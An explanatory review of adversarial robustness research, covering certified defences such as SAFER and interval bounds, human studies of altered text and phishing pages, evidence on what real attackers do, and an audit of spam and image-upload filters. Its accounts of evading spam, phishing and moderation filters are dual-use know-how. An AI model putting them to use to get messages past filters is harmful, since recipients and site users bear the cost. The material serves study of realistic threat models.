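*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) smooths a text by replacing its words with random synonyms. The certificate depends on how much the words' synonym lists overlap. Suppose "good" can become "good", "great" or "fine", and "great" can become "good", "great" or "superb". The lists share two of their three words, so swapping "good" for "great" changes the random text in at most a third of cases.

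If the original label had a probability of 0.9, it keeps at least 0.57 after this swap. Two such swaps could reduce it to 0.34, so the certificate covers only one. If the lists were identical, the swaps would have no effect, because both texts would produce each random version with the same probability. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar comparison of probabilities to explain the bound. *CluCERT* (2025) combines the two kinds of randomness, masking some words and replacing them with similar ones.

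For graphs, Wollschläger and colleagues describe a method that adds each absent edge with one probability and removes each existing edge with another. The two probabilities have to differ because most graphs have few of their possible edges. In a graph with 1,000 nodes and 2,000 edges, adding each absent edge with a probability of 1% would create almost 5,000 false edges. The certificate has separate limits for the number of edges an attacker adds and the number they remove.

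Computing the smoothed answer exactly requires running the classifier on all 2ⁿ versions of a graph with n possible edges, so researchers estimate it from samples. Wollschläger and colleagues propose a quantum algorithm that would need quadratically fewer runs, for example, roughly a thousand where ordinary sampling needs a million.

### Interval bounds over a list of substitutes

A defender who knows the attacker's synonym list can sometimes certify every combination of substitutions without random sampling. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) is an early example. At each position, the method finds the lowest and highest value that any permitted word has for each component of its embedding. These ranges form a box, from which the method calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could produce. If the correct label has the highest score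 even in the worst case, no combination of listed words can change the answer.

A 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word has about 10¹⁹ versions, including the original. Interval bounds cover all of them with about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

The disadvantage is that the box contains vectors that belong to no word. Take the earlier model that labels a one-word review as positive if 0.3 + 0.5a + b is above zero, and suppose the list contains three words:

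| Point | Embedding (a, b) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | (1.0, 0) | 0.80 |
| "great" | (1.2, −0.5) | 0.40 |
| "superb" | (2.0, −1.0) | 0.30 |
| Worst corner of the box | (1.0, −1.0) | −0.20 |

All three words are safe, but the method can't certify the review because the worst corner has a negative score. That corner combines the a value of "good" with the b value of "superb".

A tighter region would contain only blends of the listed words. In this linear model, its lowest score would be 0.30, which is exact. In a neural network, however, even a blend of two safe words can get the wrong label, as in the earlier example of words at 1 and −1. Such a region is also hard to track through many layers, so methods use boxes instead, and the error grows with each layer. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1 because it ignores that both terms are the same number.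 Zeng and colleagues say that these loose bounds make the method hard to apply to networks as large as BERT.

### Checking every member of a small set

Exhaustive checking avoids both the looseness of interval bounds and the uncertainty of sampling. At 1,000 sentences a second, a classifier can process all 596,000 altered versions of the earlier 20-word sentence in about ten minutes. If none changes the label, the certificate is exact for that list and that budget. The 200-word text from the same example has far too many versions to check.

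Smoothing can also be computed exactly for short texts. There are only 15,504 ways to mask five words out of 20, so a computer could classify every masked version instead of estimating the probabilities. Zeng and colleagues give the number as 1,860,480 because they count the same five words in a different order as a new choice.

### When the certified set is not the attacker's set

Zhang and colleagues certified that BERT-tiny's answer stays the same for 95 of 100 film-review sentences when their embeddings shift by up to 0.002. No other text has embeddings that close to the original sentence's, so the result does not protect against an attacker who can only enter text.

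Enlarging the set to include other texts makes certification much harder. Zhang and colleagues also built regions that spanned five paraphrases of a sentence and tested two attention heads, parts of the model that determine how much each token draws on the others. Both heads passed the stability tests with the small ball. With the paraphrase regions, the most heavily weighted token was certifiably stable in 43–57% of cases for one head and 0–57% for the other. Some failures may reflect real differences between the paraphrases, while others may come from loose bounds or from vectors between the paraphrases that no text produces.

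The region that an image certificate covers can also differ in shape from the threat model's. For a 32 × 32 colour image, an L2 radius of 0.64 covers shifting every input by up to about 3 levels. The usual L∞ budget of 8 levels includes changes with an L2 size of 1.74, which this certificate doesn't cover. For a 224 × 224 photograph, covering the same L∞ budget requires an L2 radius of about 12.2, four times the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues report.

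The L2 ball can also exclude changes that are almost harmless. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and gives an image a score of 0.5, the exact L2 radius for that image is 0.90. Moving one input across its full range is a change of size 1, which is outside the ball, but it lowers the score by only 0.01. An attacker would need about 50 such changes to reach the decision boundary.

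For text, a certificate can cover edits that reverse the meaning. A certificate that covers any one-word edit to "I loved this film" also covers "I hated this film". If the classifier labels the first sentence as positive, the certificate guarantees that it also labels the second as positive, which is wrong. The same certificate doesn't cover "This film was a delight", which has the same meaning but differs by several words. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

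Synonym lists avoid most reversals of meaning, but their certificates don't cover inserted words, paraphrases, or synonyms missing from the defender's list. Zeng and colleagues point out that a defender can't know the attacker's list in advance, and that some attackers misspell words instead. A certificate based on a thesaurus doesn't cover a spammer's change from "free" to "fr3e", but a deletion certificate for one word does, because it allows any replacement.

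## How to judge whether an adversarial example is a realistic threat

Certificates and attack success rates describe a classifier's robustness to the set of perturbations the researchers chose, so they are evidence about a real attacker only if that set resembles what the attacker can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most work on defences never checked this. They found more than fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a norm budget. They also looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to keep the change undetectable, and found none.

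### Five sets of limits

Gilmer and colleagues describe five "action spaces", or sets of options that an attacker might have:

| Action space | Starting input | What the attacker must respect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random input | Nobody can tell the new version from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random input | The content stays the same | A pirated sports broadcast |
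| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice | The input looks or sounds genuine | A recording that gives a voice assistant a hidden command while someone is listening |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice | The input carries a certain kind of content or does a certain job | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

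A perturbation set is defined around a single starting input, so it models the pirate, who has a particular broadcast to show, better than the spammer, who can write a new message from scratch.

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid has to get past a program that compares streams with the copyrighted original. The viewers can see that the picture has been cropped or that someone has filmed a television screen, but they put up with it because they want to watch the fight. The pirate therefore has to keep the match watchable but doesn't have to hide the changes. Cropping and enlarging the picture, or rotating it, takes it far outside the usual norm ball, so a norm-bounded test leaves out methods that pirates already use.

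Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker needs the classifier to make a mistake. Researchers often motivate their work with the example of a stop sign whose subtle pattern fools a self-driving car. Someone who wants cars to miss the sign could instead put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

An attacker may not need to alter the input, and can instead submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Hummel and colleagues trained a spam classifier that missed 5 of the 71 unaltered spam messages in its test set. Sending more unaltered spam would have worked better than the researchers' preset edits, which got no messages through. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes this attack easier.

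### What norm-bounded tests are good for

One defence of the norm ball is that a robust model should at least withstand the perturbations inside it. The argument is strong for images. Faint noise doesn't change an image's correct label, so any misclassification it causes is a real error, and a model that fails on faint noise will also fail against an attacker who can add faint noise or anything stronger.

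But passing the test is only weak evidence that a network resists stronger changes. Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on the MNIST network that Mądry and others had trained to resist L∞ changes of 0.3. The first changed only pixels well away from the ink, but by any amount. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. The second used no knowledge of the network and drew a line across the digit at a random angle. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

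Passing can also cost ordinary accuracy. If a share p of all inputs comes from attackers, a model with ordinary accuracy a and robust accuracy r has an overall accuracy of

(1 − p) × a + p × r.

Suppose an ordinary model classifies 95% of ordinary inputs and 0% of attackers' inputs correctly, while a hardened model classifies 87% and 50% correctly. The hardened model is better only if attackers supply more than about 14% of inputs. If a mistake on an attacker's input does ten times as much harm as any other mistake, this break-even share falls to 1.6%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison in which it was 7.1%.

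Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh these errors. He argued that the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than how easily an attacker can find such inputs, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method tests only one point around each image, yet the model very often misclassifies that point. This is a good reason to treat adversarial examples differently from ordinary test errors, but it applies only to an attacker who can compute the gradient or build a good substitute model.

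Another argument for the norm ball is that it is a well-defined research problem. In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 neither hope had worked out well. The best defences trained directly on the norm-bounded attack and didn't carry over to other changes, and later attacks had broken 18 published defences. AutoAttack and certificates have since made evaluation more reliable.

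The case for norm balls as a research tool doesn't depend on any attacker. In his slides *attacks that matter* (2021), Nicholas Carlini writes of defences, "I care that we learn something new", and says he doesn't care whether they are robust. Experiments with norm balls have taught researchers a great deal, including how gradients can be misleading. But a paper that justifies its norm ball on these grounds can't also claim that its results make a deployed product more secure.

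The last defence is that real attackers can sometimes make norm-bounded changes, even if they can make others too. Whether this helps depends on how the tested set and the attacker's real options overlap:

| Relation | Example | If the test finds an adversarial example | If a proof rules out adversarial examples in the tested set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can make every tested change, and others | Faint noise on an uploaded picture | The attacker could use it, given enough access to find it | The attacker may still succeed with another change |
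| The tested set includes everything the attacker can do, and more | PGD on botnet records | The attacker may be unable to produce it | The attacker can't succeed either |
| The sets only partly overlap | A limit on the number of changed malware features | The attacker may be unable to produce it | The attacker may still succeed with another change |

A successful norm-bounded attack on an image file can be good evidence of a weakness, but many defence papers infer safety from failed attacks, which are poor evidence for it.

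### Whether people accept altered text

Anyone can send text with swapped or misspelled words, so these changes look more realistic than faint noise, but the altered text may not do what the attacker wants. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) list four possible requirements: the same meaning, correct grammar, few changed characters, and nothing to make a reader suspicious. Which ones matter depends on the attacker. They give the example of people who download an illegal PDF and don't care that someone has altered it, as long as they can read it.

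They then checked TextFooler and an older genetic attack, both of which had been presented as preserving meaning and grammar. TextFooler had turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the altered texts kept the original meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's than in the originals. People shown a mixture of real and altered film-review sentences identified them correctly 69.2% of the time.

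When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds and added the grammar checker, its success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film-review sentences and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. After these changes, people agreed on average that the film-review sentences kept their meaning, though they could still pick out altered ones 58.8% of the time. The stricter limit on word similarity caused most of the drop, since removing that limit alone raised the success rate on film reviews to 52.9%.

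Morris and colleagues also tested whether a weak greedy search explained the low success rate. Under the same strict rules, a genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of sentences, only slightly more than the greedy search, although it used about 4,400 queries per sentence instead of 27. Many of the earlier successes had therefore depended on loose rules. The result is from 2020 and covers only synonym swaps against models of that period. Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would do against full paraphrases that keep the meaning.

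*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a later, larger survey of 378 adults. The researchers recruited 178 of them through advertisements on LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the rest through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They ran nine word-based attacks on models that label reviews as positive or negative, using texts of up to 50 words.

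Each participant first saw five altered texts and five originals in random order, each without its other version. They labelled each text as positive or negative, said whether a computer had altered it and, if so, marked the words they suspected. They then learned how many words had been changed in four more texts, looked for the changes, and finally compared those four texts with the originals.

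| Text | Labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All altered reviews | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov's attack | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

People were less suspicious of BAE's texts than of most others, but labelled their sentiment correctly only slightly more often than chance. Many of BAE's successful attacks had probably changed the sentiment, which would make the model's new answer correct. TextFooler's texts usually kept their sentiment but looked odd. Changing more words made a text look more suspicious but didn't affect how often people labelled it correctly. Participants found 45% of the changed words in texts they suspected, and 52% when they knew how many words had been changed.

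Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing text attacks are impractical where people are involved, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Participants got 28% of the altered texts wrong, but they also got 11% of the originals wrong, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate. Participants were told to expect altered text, so they may have looked harder than someone reading e-mail. An attacker can also read the candidates and send only the convincing ones. About 40% of the altered texts aroused no suspicion, even among people looking for signs of alteration.

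Readers' suspicion may not matter to a spammer either. Gilmer and colleagues cite work on spammers' common trick of misspelling words that filters associated with spam. Someone who wants cheap pills can read "fr3e" and may not care that it is misspelled. The earlier spelling-correction check shows that a filter could remove many such edits, but not that readers would reject them.

Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords, so they have to look genuine. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 235 people each. Each person saw screenshots of 15 pages and was asked which were phishing. Some were ordinary phishing pages. Others were phishing pages that the researchers had altered until their own detector missed them, or real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector.

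| Phishing page | Share of viewers who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| With added typing errors | 85% |
| With a new background, extra images at the bottom, or a visible password | 50–56% |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

The amount of a page that changes is a poor guide to whether people will notice. A few wrong letters showed people that the page was fake, while a new background covering much of the screen made no measurable difference. Only 4% of the comments that the researchers analysed for pages with a new background mentioned it. The effect of a change also depends on what the page is for, since a misspelling that suits a pill seller's page can make a fake bank login unconvincing.

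The real evasive pages were easier to recognise than ordinary phishing, but they could still be worth making for an attacker. Suppose a filter stops 98% of ordinary phishing pages, and one person sees each page that gets through. At Yuan and colleagues' recognition rates, 100 ordinary pages would fool about one person, while 100 evasive pages would fool about 37 if all of them got through.

### What attackers do in practice

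The main evidence on real attackers is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which concludes that attackers use simple tactics. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to check by hand. Most were simply unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that phishers had known for decades, such as blurred logos and patterned backgrounds. (Yuan and colleagues describe the 9,000 pages as ones the detector missed, which is a stronger claim.)

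The finding concerns how attackers look for changes, and doesn't show that they prefer discrete changes to continuous ones. For example, blurring a logo is a continuous change that an attacker can make without computing a gradient.

Real systems also give attackers less access and feedback than most experiments do. Facebook's spam detection, another of the case studies, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning models at the end. Spammers don't see the result immediately, so they can't easily tell which change helped. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger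 systems.

How practical an attack is depends on the time it takes as well as the number of queries. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their own knowledge of phishing. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

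In slides presented in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". They are right to be cautious, because incident databases contain only what someone noticed and reported, and you can't tell from a finished phishing page how its author designed it.

Later papers add little direct observation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malicious purpose, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goal. On network intrusion, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) repeats that Apruzzese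 and his co-authors could not identify any attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still relies on Apruzzese's work for the same point. It adds that outsiders have no access to a deployed detector's gradients and that nobody designs such detectors to answer outsiders' queries. Much of the argument up to 2026 therefore still rests on the 2022 investigation.

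An attacker without gradients could use fuzzing, which means trying random changes and keeping the best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes, without observing any attackers, that such an attacker would otherwise follow the same strategy as the paper's gradient-guided attack. This is plausible, since TextFooler and the genetic attacks also succeed without gradients. A gradient attack in an experiment can then stand in for a long search without gradients, but only if the real system allows enough queries for that search.

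### One audit, two filters

The same six questions apply to any experiment. The answers below are typical, and an audit would check them against the particular service.

| Question | Spam filter | Image-upload filter |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input? | The spammer, who writes the whole message | The uploader, who may need one particular picture or may accept any prohibited one |
| In what form? | An e-mail with text, links and a sender's address | An image file, which the site may resize and compress again |
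| What must survive? | The offer and a working link | A recognisable person or scene |
| Who inspects it? | The recipient, who sees only the final version | Other users, and moderators if someone reports it |
| What access, and how many queries? | Whether test messages reach the spammer's own inbox | Accepted or rejected, with a possible ban after a few attempts |
| What is the final valid input? | The message as it arrives at the filter | The picture after the site has processed the file |

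**The spam filter.** Take Kuleshov's word-swapping attack, which cut a spam classifier's accuracy to 39.8%.

The spammer controls the whole message, so the experiment shows that many existing messages could be altered to evade this network. A failed attack wouldn't have shown that the network would stop spammers, because they could write something different or send more unaltered messages.

The attack changes the words of an e-mail, which a spammer can also do, so the result applies to e-mail text. An attack on embeddings alone would not show this. A filter that also checks the sender's address or sending rate might still stop the message, so the experiment shows only that the attack beats the text classifier.

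An altered spam message must still convey its offer, so replacing "application" with "petition" doesn't matter as long as the recipient understands what to do. A high similarity score isn't necessary for this, and it isn't enough if a word swap spoils the link or the price. To claim that the spam still works, the researchers would have to ask people what the message offers and whether they would respond.

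The recipient of an altered spam message never sees the original, so a study of whether recipients find the message suspicious should show the altered version alone, as in the first part of Dyrmishi's survey. The study should also use the kind of spam in question, because a result for pill advertisements does not support claims about messages that pretend to come from a bank.

The experiment's weakest assumption is about the attacker's access to the filter. For a message of 100 words with 20 substitutes each, a greedy search for ten swaps needs about 19,000 queries, each of which returns a score. A spammer who sends test messages to their own account learns only whether each one reached the inbox. The experiment can therefore support a claim about an attacker who has a copy of the network. A claim about an ordinary spammer would require a label-only attack that uses few queries, or a test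 of whether examples made on a substitute model also fool the filter.

The researchers measured the 39.8% accuracy on the altered messages themselves, so it applies to real text. If a filter corrects spelling or removes odd characters before classifying a message, the test has to include those steps for its results to apply to that filter.

Suppose researchers run PGD against an image-upload filter, with full access to its network and a budget of 8/255, and the network then misses 90% of prohibited pictures.

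The experiment uses fixed starting images, which suits the case of an uploader who needs a particular picture to harass someone. A troll who only wants to get something offensive onto the site can choose among many pictures. If the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each unaltered picture, a troll with 100 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. High robust accuracy therefore doesn't show that the filter is safe against the troll unless its error rate on unaltered pictures is also very low.

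Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel, so they could send almost any image in the norm ball. A successful attack in that ball can therefore count as one an uploader could carry out. The same experiment wouldn't support this conclusion for a pattern meant for a printed photograph or a camera.

The person or scene has to stay recognisable, but the attacker can still add borders, crop the image or draw lines on it. The 90% figure can support a claim that the filter has a weakness. A figure of 0% could have supported a claim that the filter resists these faint changes under PGD, but not that it resists content-preserving changes in general.

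Viewers may not mind visible changes, and some may welcome the picture, so the attacker gains little by hiding the changes. However, users can report the picture, so an experiment that measures only the filter's first decision can show that the picture gets onto the site but not that it stays there.

PGD with full access shows what someone could do with a copy of the network. An outsider may have only a few attempts before a ban, and the random lines that fooled the MNIST network model this attacker better. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a median of six attempts implies that each has about an 11% chance of success. An attacker with three attempts would then succeed about 29% of the time, and one with 50 attempts almost always. An experiment supports the claim that a filter is vulnerable to ordinary uploaders only if the reported attack succeeds within the number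 of attempts the site allows.

Finally, the researchers have to save each picture as a file, pass it through the site's resizing and compression, and test the result. If they measured the 90% on unrounded pixel values, they can claim only that the network misclassifies some inputs close to these images. An uploader may not be able to exploit those errors, because rounding or the site's processing may undo the perturbations that cause them.
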